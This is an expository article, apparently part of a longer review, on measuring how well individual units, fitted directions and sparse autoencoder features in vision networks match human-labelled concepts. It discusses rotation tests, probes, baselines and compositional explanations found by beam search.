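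Bau and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they widened AlexNet. Increasing the fifth layer from 256 to 768 units produced many more unique detectors, but going to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few more. They suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that only a limited number of concepts help to classify scenes. The model has a fixed pool of concepts, as in their second explanation. A limited list of labels would also make the count level off.

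Width may not explain the whole increase in detectors at 768 units, because Bau and colleagues also removed AlexNet's fully connected layers and connected the fifth layer's averaged activation maps directly to the scene categories. They compared this network with a standard AlexNet, not with a 256-unit network that had the same change. The wider network had more detectors but was about half a percentage point less accurate.

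Wide layers also contain many units with the same label. Freiesleben notes that up to 37 ResNet units share the label "airplane". In ResNet-152, the number of detectors for an object had a correlation of only 0.08 with their average IoU.

### The rotation test

All these counts treat single units as the natural things to label. But researchers could also score a direction, meaning a weighted combination of a layer's units, as if it were one unit. Bau and colleagues consider two hypotheses about why single units match concepts:

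- Hypothesis 1: most directions match some concept, so single units do too. Labelling units is then no more meaningful than labelling random combinations of them.
- Hypothesis 2: such matches are unusual, and training produces a special set of axes in which concepts line up with single units.

They treated the first hypothesis as the default because Szegedy and colleagues had earlier found no difference between single units and random combinations. Replacing the units with random combinations should leave the number of unique detectors about the same if the first hypothesis is right, and reduce it if the second is right.

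At each position in its grid, AlexNet's fifth layer produces 256 numbers, one per unit. Together they form a vector f(x), a point in a space with 256 axes. Bau and colleagues multiplied this vector by a random orthogonal matrix Q, which rotates the space without stretching it. Each new "unit" is a weighted sum of all the old ones:

rᵢ = Qᵢ₁f₁(x) + Qᵢ₂f₂(x) + … + Qᵢ,₂₅₆f₂₅₆(x)

Rotating two units, one for lamps and one for sky, by 45 degrees would give (lamp − sky)/√2 and (lamp + sky)/√2. The second is active on both lamps and sky, so it matches neither well. With 256 units, the squared weights in each sum add up to 1, so a typical weight is about 1/16 and each new unit blends the entire layer.

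To draw Q, the researchers filled a 256 by 256 matrix with random numbers from a normal distribution. They then used the Gram-Schmidt procedure to adjust the columns one by one so that all were at right angles to each other and had length 1, which makes every rotation equally likely.

The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors. For a layer with 64 of them, that would leave about 13.

Bau and colleagues also tried partial rotations, written Q^α, with α between 0 and 1. A full rotation in 256 dimensions turns each of 128 planes by some angle, and Q^α turns each plane by a fraction α of that angle. The number of unique detectors fell as α increased. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet. The count fell in both networks, and fell more in the scene network, which had more unique detectors before rotation.

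### The same outputs from rotated units

Rotation need not change anything the network outputs. Let g be the part of the network after the fifth layer, so that the whole network computes g(f(x)). Define a new final part that first undoes the rotation:

g′(r) = g(Qᵀr)

For an orthogonal matrix, QᵀQ is the identity matrix I, which leaves every vector unchanged. The rotated network therefore computes

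g′(Qf(x)) = g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x))

The two networks give the same answer for every picture, so their accuracy is equal, but one has far fewer unique detectors. We therefore cannot judge from accuracy alone how well a network's units align with human concepts.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether later layers could learn from rotated units. They took an AlexNet with 50.3% accuracy on scenes, froze everything up to the pooling step after the fifth layer, and retrained the remaining layers from scratch. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with the original units and 51.7% with rotated ones. The first retrained layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix W, so replacing W with WQᵀ would exactly cancel the rotation Q. The experiment shows that ordinary training can find a solution about as good.

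### A random direction is a weak rival

The test supports the limited claim that AlexNet's units align with labelled concepts better than random directions do. Meaningless units passing the cutoff by luck can't explain most of the original count, because rotated units go through the same search for the best label on the same pictures, with masks of about the same size, yet cover far fewer concepts. But about a fifth of the count remains after rotation, so passing the cutoff doesn't show that a unit aligns with a concept better than a random blend of units does.

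The rotation test does not show that single units are the best directions to study. Suppose the best match for "lamp" is a combination of three units. In 256 dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random direction and that combination varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/16. A similarity of 0.5 would be eight standard deviations from the average, so a random rotation would almost never produce an axis that close to the combination, just as it would almost never produce one that close to a single unit. A fairer test would compare single units with directions that researchers choose using labels or that a training procedure finds, as in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025).

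Some other evidence that the units' axes are special doesn't require concept labels. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compares small ResNets trained from different random starting weights. Units from different networks matched each other better than they matched randomly rotated axes, and the match worsened gradually as the rotation increased. This suggests that separate training runs arrive at partly similar units. But *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) retrains later layers after a random rotation and finds that networks don't need a unique set of axes to reach the same accuracy.

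### How activation functions single out units

Activation functions change each unit's value separately. The most common one in the networks above is ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* that ReLU could explain why single units are special.

They ask which changes to a layer's values before ReLU can be undone by a matrix afterwards. In symbols, they look for invertible matrices A for which some matrix B satisfies

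ReLU(Ax) = B ReLU(x)

for every x. Reordering the units works, and so does multiplying each unit by a positive number. For example, doubling a value before ReLU has the same effect as doubling it afterwards. Godfrey and colleagues prove that nothing else works except combinations of these two changes.

The next layer's weights can't always undo a rotation applied before ReLU. For example, ReLU turns both (1, −1) and (1, −2) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the two points by 45 degrees, they become (1.41, 0) and (2.12, −0.71), which ReLU turns into (1.41, 0) and (2.12, 0). No matrix can turn both of these results back into (1, 0).

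Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem because they rotated the values after ReLU. Godfrey and colleagues rotated the values before ReLU in a small classifier, froze that part of the network and trained the later layers further. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they only reordered and rescaled the units.

ReLU gives the layer what *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls a privileged basis, which encourages features to line up with units but doesn't guarantee it. Without an activation function, a network could rotate its axes freely and compensate in the next layer, so nothing in the arithmetic would favour single units.

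Godfrey and colleagues tested this prediction by dissecting three ImageNet classifiers. Two were ResNet-50s, whose layers are grouped into blocks that each add their input to their output and normally pass the sum through ReLU. The researchers removed this last ReLU from one ResNet-50 and retrained the network to 76.1% accuracy. The third was a ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design that also has no activation function after the addition.

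| Network | Activation function after the sum | Effect of rotation on the share of units that are detectors |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | falls |
| Modified ResNet-50 | none | stays about the same |
| ConvNeXt | none | rises |

The two networks with no activation function at this point also had far fewer detectors before rotation. The comparison between the ResNets supports the idea that the advantage of single units depends on the activation function. It is more informative than the comparison with ConvNeXt, which differs from the ResNets in many other ways. The rise in ConvNeXt's count after rotation is harder to explain. Rotation should make no difference if no axes are special, but random directions did better than units. The count also rose in a layer inside the blocks of the modified ResNet-50.

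The analysis also weakens Bau and colleagues' explanation of why batch normalisation reduced the detector count in AlexNet. Batch normalisation treats each unit separately, allowing additional rescaling but no mixing between units, so it gives a ReLU network no new freedom to rotate the axes. Some other effect on training may have reduced the count.

Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested the cause more directly by designing activation functions that favour directions other than the units' own axes. In small networks trained to reproduce their input images, activations then clustered around the new directions rather than the units' axes. This is good evidence that activation functions can determine which directions are special, though most of the results concern where activations cluster, not whether the directions match human concepts.

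Even in ReLU networks, units match only partly from one network to another. Godfrey and colleagues connected the early layers of one network to the later layers of another with the same design but different starting weights. When the connection could only reorder and rescale units, the combined network lost less than about ten percentage points of accuracy at most layers. With an unrestricted linear connection it lost almost nothing, so some of the information the two networks share must lie in combinations of units.

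### Vision transformers and other newer models

A vision transformer divides a picture into square patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers, called a token. From the first layer on, a step called attention lets each token take in information from all the others. With patches 16 pixels wide, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives a grid of 14 by 14 tokens, slightly finer than AlexNet's fifth-layer maps. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) places each token's values back at its patch and dissects the resulting map.

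However, a high value at one patch may reflect something elsewhere in the picture. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) mapped concepts extracted from a transformer. A few concepts based on colour or texture, such as a banana's yellow peel, appeared in the right place, but object parts that were easy to locate in convolutional networks did not. A low IoU in a transformer could therefore mean either that a unit is unrelated to a concept or that its information about the concept is in the wrong patch. This may be one reason pixel-based detector counts for transformers are scarce.

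In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) used CLIP-Dissect instead of masks to label 768 units in each of the 12 blocks of four vision transformers. The labels came from a list of 20,000 common words. CLIP-Dissect uses a model trained on captioned pictures to judge how well words fit a picture. It gives each unit the word that best fits the pictures that activate the unit most strongly.

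Concepts appeared across the layers in the same order as in AlexNet: colours first, then textures and materials, then objects and natural things. Small receptive fields partly force this order in convolutional networks, but every block of a transformer can draw on the whole picture. The order therefore seems to reflect something more general about how networks learn to process pictures.

Early blocks had fewer than 100 different labels, and late blocks had about twice as many. All the blocks have the same number of units, so width can't explain the increase. Early blocks had more units with duplicate labels, including 19 labelled "green" in the first block of one network. Dorszewski and colleagues kept only the units that scored above their layer's average, which was always around 310 to 330 of the 768, so their results can't be used to compare the share of interpretable units between layers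 or networks.

The early result on self-supervision holds for some methods but not others. MAE, one of the four transformers, learned by filling in missing parts of pictures. Nearly half of its labelled units in the middle blocks matched textures or materials, and it tended to have the fewest different labels. DINOv2, which also learned without human labels, had a high share of units for natural things in late blocks and a steep rise in object units in the last block. On average, its units matched their assigned concepts better than those of the other three transformers, including the one trained with human labels.

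Training with labels may still make concepts easier to detect in a network's units. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) looked for groups of units whose positive or negative signs identify a concept. They detected 11 of 12 broad ImageNet categories in a transformer trained with labels and 9 in a DINOv2 network of the same design trained without them. The test favours the label-trained network because its labels came from ImageNet.

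Newer architectures have not been steadily more interpretable. In tests with people, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) finds that units in ConvNeXt and a vision transformer were less interpretable than those in the much older GoogLeNet. *VisionLogic* (2025) observes in a set of examples that a vision transformer tends to spread a concept over more units than a ResNet. One possible reason it gives is the transformer's activation function, GELU, which lets small negative values through where ReLU would give zero.

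Dorszewski and colleagues labelled units whose outputs a transformer block adds to a running total without first passing them through an activation function. By the argument of Godfrey and colleagues, there is no reason to expect these units to match concepts better than random directions would, even if many have sensible labels. A rotation test would show whether they do. However, activation functions may not be the only influence. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) finds that the axes of this running total are slightly special in language models, even though no activation function is applied there. The effect is much weaker than in convolutional vision networks.

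## Scoring directions and learned features instead of single units

In the rotation test, single units matched more concepts than random combinations of units did. A combination fitted to a concept or found by a training procedure could still do better than any single unit. Some researchers fit directions to labelled pixels, while others train sparse autoencoders, which find directions without labels.

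### More features than units

AlexNet's fifth layer has 256 units, while Broden has 1,197 concepts. *Net2Vec* uses this kind of comparison to argue that a network must represent at least some concepts with combinations of units. The argument depends on how many concepts the network needs to distinguish, which may be far fewer than 1,197.

A layer could hold more features than it has units by storing them as overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Suppose a layer has two units, and the network gives lamps the values (1, 0), sky (0, 1) and grass (0.7, 0.7). Later layers can distinguish all three, but grass involves both units, and the first unit is active for both lamps and grass, which are unrelated. If one location contained both a lamp and sky, their values would add up to (1, 1), which could be confused with a large amount of grass.

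Larger layers can fit many more directions with much less overlap. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) explain in *Probing the Probes* that a space with n dimensions holds at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with n. Small overlaps still add up when many features are present at once, so superposition works best when only a few are present.

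Units and concepts can also fail to match one to one for simpler reasons. One fifth-layer unit in *Net2Vec* matches sheep, horses and cows, apparently because it responds to the torso of a grazing animal. A concept can also need several units because its examples look different from one another. Zhou and colleagues' six lamp units, each for a different type of lamp, would probably match "lamp" better together than any one does alone, whether or not the layer uses superposition.

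### Learning one weight per unit

Fong and Vedaldi, who wrote *Net2Vec*, studied an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, using the 682 Broden concepts that have pixel masks. The usual 0.5% threshold turns each unit's activation map into a grid of ones and zeros. For each concept, they then learned one weight wₖ for every unit k in a layer. The prediction for a picture x is

M(x) = σ(Σₖ wₖ · 1[Aₖ(x) > Tₖ])

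Here Aₖ is the activation map of unit k, Tₖ is its threshold, and 1[…] equals one where the activation exceeds the threshold and zero elsewhere. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A location counts as part of the concept if this value is above 0.5, which happens when the weighted sum is positive. For example, a "dog" direction might give a weight of 2 to a unit for snouts, 1.5 to a unit for fur and −3 to a unit for grass. A location where only the fur and grass units are active would have a weighted sum of −1.5, so it would not count as dog.

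Training adjusts the weights to reduce the errors at each pixel of the training pictures. The table shows how often the learned weights did at least as well as the best single unit on separate validation pictures. The last column covers a related task, deciding whether a picture contains the concept anywhere, and includes all 1,189 concepts that had validation pictures.

| Layer | Predicting masks | Recognising pictures |
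|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| 2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| 3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| 4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| 5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

Weighted sums also had higher average scores than single units. Fong and Vedaldi report improvements of two to four times for networks trained with labels and five to six times for self-supervised ones. This suggests that the self-supervised networks, which had few object detectors in earlier counts, held more information about objects than those counts implied, but spread it over more units.

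In the fifth layer, the best unit beat the learned weights for about 166 concepts. A perfect search for weights would never do worse than the best unit on the training pictures, because giving that unit a weight of 1 and all the others 0 would reproduce its mask. The result therefore doesn't show that a single unit holds all of the layer's information about these concepts. Fong and Vedaldi trace the failures to concepts with few training pictures, mostly between 10 and 100, and to objects that cover less than 1% of a picture, for which training was unstable.

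To find out how many units a concept needs, they kept only the units with the largest weights and learned new weights for those. The average IoU peaked at 8 units for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. For parts and materials it fell when they added more units, which they attribute to training becoming harder. The number of units that worked best with this training procedure may therefore differ from the number that carry information about the concept.

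For 82% of concepts in the fifth layer, units with a higher individual IoU tended to get larger positive weights in the learned direction. The best direction for "dog" is largely a sum of units that each match dogs fairly well.

### Mask size and the choice of pictures

Some of the improvement may come from larger masks. A single unit's mask covers only about 0.5% of the pixels, which limits its IoU with large concepts, but a weighted sum's mask has no fixed size. Suppose sky covers 10% of the pixels, and ten units are active only on sky, each on a different part of it. Each unit covers 0.5% of the pixels, so its IoU is 0.05, the highest possible for a mask of that size. Their sum covers 5% of the pixels and has an IoU of 0.5.

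Colours fit this explanation because they cover large areas, and they needed by far the most units and improved by up to four times. Materials fit it less well, because their scores peaked at eight units even though wood and metal can also cover large surfaces. Fong and Vedaldi could have separated the two effects by giving each single unit a looser threshold for large concepts.

Unlike Network Dissection, *Net2Vec* learns and scores its weights for "dog" using only pictures that contain a dog. If few of those pictures also contain a cat, training does little to penalize weights that respond equally well to cats. The resulting directions for "dog" and "cat" have a cosine similarity of 0.81, and those for "wheel" and "bicycle" 0.86. Fong and Vedaldi take such similarities as a sign that the directions capture relations between concepts, but the similarities could also mean that the directions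 are not very specific to their concepts.

### What a good fit shows

A fitted direction, unlike a single unit, comes from a search for weights that reproduce a label, so a good fit may reveal what one can extract from a layer rather than what the network represents. For example, each pixel in a photograph has values for red, green and blue, and the sum red + green − 2 × blue is high for yellow pixels. Someone with colour labels could learn these weights and get a reasonable yellow detector, although nothing in the image file corresponds to yellow. Similarly, weights fitted to 256 units may form a lamp detector that no later layer computes.

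A fitted direction may also rely on things that appear alongside the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-50 with 148 objects from Broden. They used linear probes, which are classifiers that learn a direction from labelled examples. Each probe was trained on 50 pictures with the object and 50 without. The layer they studied has 2,048 units, each with a 7 by 7 map, which gives 100,352 values per picture. With so many adjustable weights, a probe can separate almost any two groups of 50 pictures, and the probes classified every training picture correctly. On new pictures their average accuracy was 81%, compared with 50% for guessing.

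The researchers then ran each probe on more pictures without the object and collected 50 that it wrongly accepted. They trained a second probe to tell these 50 from ordinary pictures without the object. The training pictures for the second "horse" probe, for example, contained no horses. The second probes still recognised their objects with an average accuracy of 74%, and their advantage over guessing was about three quarters of the first probes' advantage. The directions of the first and second probes for the same object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the ordinary probes for "sink" and "toilet", two objects that often appear together.

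Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that probes depend heavily on spurious correlations, such as the pasture behind a horse. The experiment doesn't fully isolate these correlations, because a picture mistaken for a horse may show a cow, and the second probe could learn from body features that cows share with horses. In a more direct test, they replaced the backgrounds of the test pictures with random pictures that did not contain the object, and the probes' accuracy fell from 83% to 55%. Part of the drop may be due to pasted objects looking unnatural, but the probes could barely recognise objects without their usual surroundings.

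### Directions fitted to masks

One remedy is to fit the direction to masks instead of whole-picture labels. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues shrink each mask to the 7 by 7 grid of the layer and compute a weighted sum of the units at every position:

φ(h, w) = Σₖ vₖ zₖ(h, w)

Here zₖ(h, w) is the activation of unit k in row h and column w, and vₖ is its weight. Training adjusts the weights so that φ is high inside the mask and low outside. Unlike *Net2Vec*, this method uses the activations themselves rather than ones and zeros, and half of its training pictures do not contain the object. A "horse" direction that also responds to cows therefore fits worse if any of those pictures show cows.

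The table compares probes that use one weight per unit across the whole grid. "Evidence inside the mask" is the share of the positive values of φ that lies on the object, after shifting φ by a constant.

| Direction fitted to | Accuracy | Accuracy with new backgrounds | Evidence inside the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-picture labels | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
| Masks | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |
| Equal mix of the two | 84.8% | 58.6% | 20.5% |

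Masks made the directions less dependent on backgrounds but worse at recognising objects in ordinary pictures. The gains were modest, and just 22.5% of the evidence lay inside the object. How good that result is depends on the size of the objects, since if evidence were spread evenly over a picture, the share inside the object would equal the object's share of the area.

Street scenes with roads, buildings and vegetation strongly activated the "car" direction fitted to whole-picture labels, while shiny metal strongly activated the one fitted to masks. Shiny metal lies within the outline of a car but is a different concept, so a direction can match the masks of cars reasonably well and still respond to other metal objects.

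### Features learned without labels

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) avoids fitting directions to labels. It is a small network that learns to rewrite another network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. One common type, the TopK SAE, takes the activations x of one patch in a vision transformer and computes

z = TopK(W₁x), x̂ = W₂z

The matrix W₁ turns the activations into one value per feature, and TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. W₂ then maps the remaining features to x̂, an approximation of the original activations x. Training adjusts both matrices to make x̂ as close to x as possible. Other types of SAE penalize large feature values instead of fixing k.

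The limit on active features is essential because an SAE with more features than the layer has values could otherwise copy the activations perfectly without finding any pattern in them. If the network stores its own features in superposition, and only a few of them are present in each patch, an SAE may recover them.

Features learned by sparse autoencoders don't necessarily match human concepts. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, list several known failures. One concept may split into several features, or two concepts that often appear together may merge into a single feature. A general feature, such as one for dogs, may also stay inactive on examples that a more specialised feature covers.

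Researchers can score an SAE feature on masks like a unit, since it has a value for every patch. They often don't need to choose a threshold, because most values are exactly zero and any positive value can count as active. If 16 of 3,072 features are active in each patch, the average feature is active in 0.52% of patches, almost the same share as in Network Dissection. But a feature for sky could be active in a tenth of all patches, which would remove the size limit on its score.

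### Adding a preference for continuous regions

The maps of SAE features often have holes or cover only scattered pieces of an object. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, trace part of the problem to SAEs treating each patch separately. Shuffling a picture's patches would leave the training error unchanged, so training does not favour one feature that covers a whole ceiling over several that each cover bits of it. But neighbouring patches are related. In the vision transformer DINOv2, a patch's neighbours predict its activations better than the same number of random patches from the same picture do.

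Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, divides the features into two groups. The first describes what a patch has in common with its surroundings. The SAE estimates these features from the 12 nearest patches, without looking at the patch itself. The second group describes whatever the first leaves unexplained. Training adds a penalty

Σ ‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖²

over all pairs of neighbouring patches i and j, where sᵢ is the list of first-group feature values for patch i. Neighbours that differ make this penalty larger. A corresponding penalty on the second group favours differences between neighbours. In the TopK version, 14 of the 16 active features in each patch come from the first group.

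Mencattini and colleagues trained ordinary and spatial SAEs with 3,072 features on DINOv2's activations for ADE20K, a collection of scene photographs with pixel labels for 150 classes. For each class, they found the feature with the highest F1, an overlap score closely related to IoU, measured only on photographs that contain the class. They divided that feature's F1 by the F1 of a linear probe trained with the labels, then averaged these ratios over the classes for which the probe scored above 0.6.

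The table gives this ratio and the share of the variation in activations that each SAE reconstructed, averaged over five training runs with about 16 active features per patch.

| Type of SAE | Ratio, ordinary | Ratio, spatial | Reconstructed, ordinary | Reconstructed, spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 57.5% | 65.4% | 70.4% | 52.4% |
| BatchTopK | 55.9% | 60.3% | 69.2% | 52.4% |
| JumpReLU | 52.1% | 56.7% | 52.2% | 41.4% |
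| ReLU | 50.5% | 55.5% | 53.7% | 39.1% |

Every type of SAE matched the classes better with the spatial preference but reconstructed less of the activations. The spatial TopK version leaves almost half of the variation in DINOv2's activations unexplained, so its features describe less of what the network computes. Mencattini and colleagues consider this acceptable because most of what is lost is fine detail that changes from patch to patch. They also argue that better reconstruction does not imply better concepts, and their results for ordinary TopK SAEs support this. Increasing the number of active features per patch from 8 to 256 raised reconstruction from 61.1% to 91.2% but lowered the ratio from 58.0% to 48.0%.

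The higher ratios may partly reflect the shape of the masks. Annotators mostly mark solid regions, so filling the holes in a feature's map can raise its F1 without revealing anything new about the network. Neighbouring patches also determine whether the first group's features are active at a patch, regardless of that patch's own activations. To check whether smoothing alone explains the gain, Mencattini and colleagues trained an SAE with the smoothing penalty but only one group of features. A comparable version with two groups scored about six percentage points higher at the penalty strength they chose, but the average difference was only 0.2 points at ten times that strength.

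They chose the penalty and the division of features using scores on ADE20K, which could inflate the gains on that dataset. With the same settings on COCO-Stuff, another dataset with pixel labels, the gains ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 points.

### Comparisons with attention maps and automatic regions

In *ConceptScope*, Choi and Lim (2025) ran an earlier test on the same photographs. Their SAE learned its features from CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. For each of the 150 classes, they used ADE20K's training pictures to choose the best feature, then scored it on 2,000 validation pictures. The score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how well a feature matches the mask across all thresholds. The features averaged 0.399. Attention maps, which show how strongly a model links each part of a picture to a word, averaged 0.302 for LLaVA-NeXT and 0.098 for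 BLIP-2.

The comparison gives the SAE an advantage, because Choi and Lim used labelled masks to pick one feature per class from a large set, but simply averaged the attention maps over all layers. The result still shows that features learned without labels can locate many objects. They located large regions such as lakes better than small objects, partly because the maps have only 16 by 16 values.

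IoU for SAE features is sometimes computed without human labels. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) report an increase in IoU from 0.516 to 0.594 in one layer of a model that processes pictures and text. They compared features with regions that a program had formed by grouping patches according to the model's own attention and the distance between patches. Each feature got the score of its best-matching region. Training had also encouraged the new features to follow regions formed this way, so the increase is unsurprising and provides little evidence of alignment with human labels.

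### Choosing the best of thousands

Network Dissection takes the best of 1,197 concepts for each unit. Studies of SAEs usually do the reverse and take the best of thousands of features for each concept. Suppose a meaningless feature has a one in 1,000 chance of reaching some impressive score for "lamp". If the features are independent, the chance that at least one of N features reaches it is

1 − 0.999^N

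This is 23% for 256 features and 95% for 3,072. A larger SAE can therefore get a higher best score even if its features are no better.

Choosing the feature on some pictures and scoring it on others, as in *Net2Vec*, removes part of this advantage. But among many random directions, some will be slightly closer than others to the best direction for lamps, and they will keep that advantage on any set of pictures. To measure this remaining advantage, researchers need a baseline with the same number of random features and the same procedure for choosing the best.

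Klotz and colleagues provide such a baseline. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 features on bird photographs with labels such as "striped belly" and on everyday scenes with object labels. The labels apply to whole pictures, so the scores don't depend on location. For each SAE, they applied the same matching procedure to an untrained SAE of equal size and subtracted its score. As in the rotation test, the comparison is with random directions in the same layer. Larger untrained SAEs scored higher, as expected. After the subtraction, two of the four types of SAE scored highest on the bird photographs with only 256 and 512 features.

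| Study | What the researchers chose for each concept | Separate pictures for choosing and scoring | Random baseline of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Net2Vec* | best unit, or fitted weights | yes | no |
| Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues | fitted direction | yes | no, but probes trained without the object |
| Choi and Lim | best SAE feature | yes | no |
| Mencattini and colleagues | best SAE feature | no | no, but ordinary SAEs of equal size |
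| Klotz and colleagues | best SAE feature, or up to three | partly, with edited pictures | yes |

Mencattini and colleagues chose and scored features on the same pictures, which they had not used to train the SAEs. Chance probably inflates the scores little for common classes such as walls, which fill thousands of patches, but it may matter for rare ones. The comparison between ordinary and spatial SAEs is more reliable than the ratios themselves, because both types had 3,072 candidate features. Without a random baseline, we can't tell how much of the 57.5% an untrained SAE would have reached.

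A random baseline doesn't show whether a feature responds to the concept or to something that accompanies it. Klotz and colleagues tested this with an image-editing program that changed one thing in a picture, such as a bird's breast from plain to spotted, or removed one kind of object. A feature for spots should become active when spots are added. For TopK SAEs on bird photographs, the matching score kept rising up to 2,048 features, even after subtracting the random baseline, but the response to edits peaked at a small SAE size and then fell sharply. Some of the extra features in large SAEs therefore matched the labels without responding properly to the concept.

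It is also unclear how much individual features reflect the network rather than one training run of the SAE. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) matches features between two SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights, and estimates that close to 60% of features may depend on those weights. Average scores can be much more stable. Choi and Lim's result varied by only about 0.002 across four SAEs with different starting weights. A score such as 0.399 can therefore reliably summarize the method even if the feature that best matches "lamp" in one SAE has no close counterpart in another.

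## Describing a unit by a logical combination of concepts

Another approach still scores single units, rather than directions or learned features, but changes the labels. One word can be too simple a description, since a unit may respond to dogs without being specialised for them. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) therefore combines Broden's concepts into logical formulas such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

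Every formula has its own mask. A pixel belongs to the mask of "water OR river" if at least one label covers it, to that of "water AND blue" if both do, and to that of "water AND NOT blue" if it is water but not blue. The formula's score is the IoU between this mask and the unit's mask, as for a single concept. The length of a formula is the number of concepts in it, so Network Dissection is the special case of length one.

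Mu and Andreas studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. They used the ADE pictures, which have labels for 1,105 concepts, and kept the usual threshold of 0.5%. With three connectives available, there are about 12 billion ways to chain three different concepts, so they used a shortcut called beam search because they could not test every formula.

### Beam search on six pixels

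Beam search builds formulas one concept at a time and keeps only the best few after each step. The number it keeps is the beam width.

Suppose the collection has two pictures of three pixels each. The first shows an office with a lamp on pixels 1 and 2 and a table on pixel 3. The second shows a dining room with a table on pixel 4 and bare wall on pixels 5 and 6. "Dining room" is a scene label, so it covers the whole second picture. The unit is active on pixels 1, 2 and 4.

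| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | IoU with the unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | yes | yes | | yes | | | |
| Lamp | yes | yes | | | | | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Table | | | yes | yes | | | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| Dining room | | | | yes | yes | yes | 1/5 = 0.20 |

With a beam width of two, the search keeps "lamp" and "table". It then joins each of them to every other concept with OR, AND and AND NOT. Leaving out formulas that score zero or have the same mask as a single concept, the results are:

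| Formula | Pixels | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| lamp OR table | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.75 |
| lamp OR dining room | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 | 0.60 |
| table AND dining room | 4 | 0.33 |
| table OR dining room | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0.17 |

The search keeps the top two formulas and adds a third concept to each. None of the new formulas scores above 0.50, so it returns "lamp OR table", which scores 0.75. But "(table AND dining room) OR lamp" covers exactly pixels 1, 2 and 4 and scores 1. The search missed it because it had already dropped "table AND dining room". With a beam width of three, the search would have found it.

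Mu and Andreas used a beam width of ten, which means testing about 33,000 new formulas per step.

### Longer formulas, higher scores

The mean IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts, an increase of 68%. It rose little beyond ten concepts.

Some of the longer descriptions are more informative. For unit 106, the IoU of the best description rose from 0.05 with one concept, "bullring", to 0.12 with three and 0.17 with ten. The longest formula combines pitches, volleyball courts, baseball fields, tennis courts and other sports grounds, but excludes football fields and railings. Mu and Andreas conclude that the unit detects sports fields in general, except football fields. The single label "bullring" would have been very misleading.

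However, a concept doesn't need to fit a unit well to raise its score. Let I be the intersection and U the union for the current formula. Adding a concept with OR brings in i new pixels inside the unit's mask and e new pixels outside it. The i pixels are already part of the union, so the new score is (I + i) / (U + e). This is higher than the old score exactly when

i / e > I / U

For a unit with the average single-concept score of 0.059, adding a concept therefore raises the score even if 94% of the new pixels lie outside the unit's mask. That is still far better than chance, since 99.5% of a random region's pixels would lie outside. But the search can choose from more than a thousand concepts at every step, and finding one that raises the score is much easier than finding one that matches the unit.

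Part of the rise is also guaranteed in advance. The formulas with at most four concepts include all those with at most three, so the best score can't fall as the limit grows. Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, compared single concepts with three-concept formulas in four networks. The longer formula had the higher IoU for at least 99.8% of the units in each network.

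No formula, however long, can separate two pixels that have the same labels. If a unit is active on only half of a plain white wall, for example, every formula must include the whole wall or none of it. Such cases limit the best possible score to a value below 1, although La Rosa and Gilpin (2026) write in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* that it would approach 1 if formulas could be arbitrarily long.

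Mu and Andreas also report that longer formulas make descriptions more distinct. With single concepts, only 42% of labels belonged to just one unit, and 15 units shared "pool table". With three concepts, 97% of formulas were unique, and with ten, all were. They take this as evidence that units are more specialised than Network Dissection suggests. But with billions of possible formulas, two units that do nearly the same thing will rarely get the same one, because small differences between their masks are enough to change the last concept in the chain.

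### Separating structure from flexibility

Two comparisons would show how much of the rise reflects the units themselves.

One is to choose each formula on some pictures and score it on others, as *Net2Vec* did for its weighted sums of units.

The other check is to run the same search on masks that there is no particular reason to expect to match concepts, such as those of randomly rotated units. Like the masks of real units, these are clumped, and they cover the same share of the pixels. If their mean IoU also rose by 0.04 between one and ten concepts, the rise for real units would not be evidence of anything specific to those units. As with SAE features, scoring on separate pictures can't replace this baseline.

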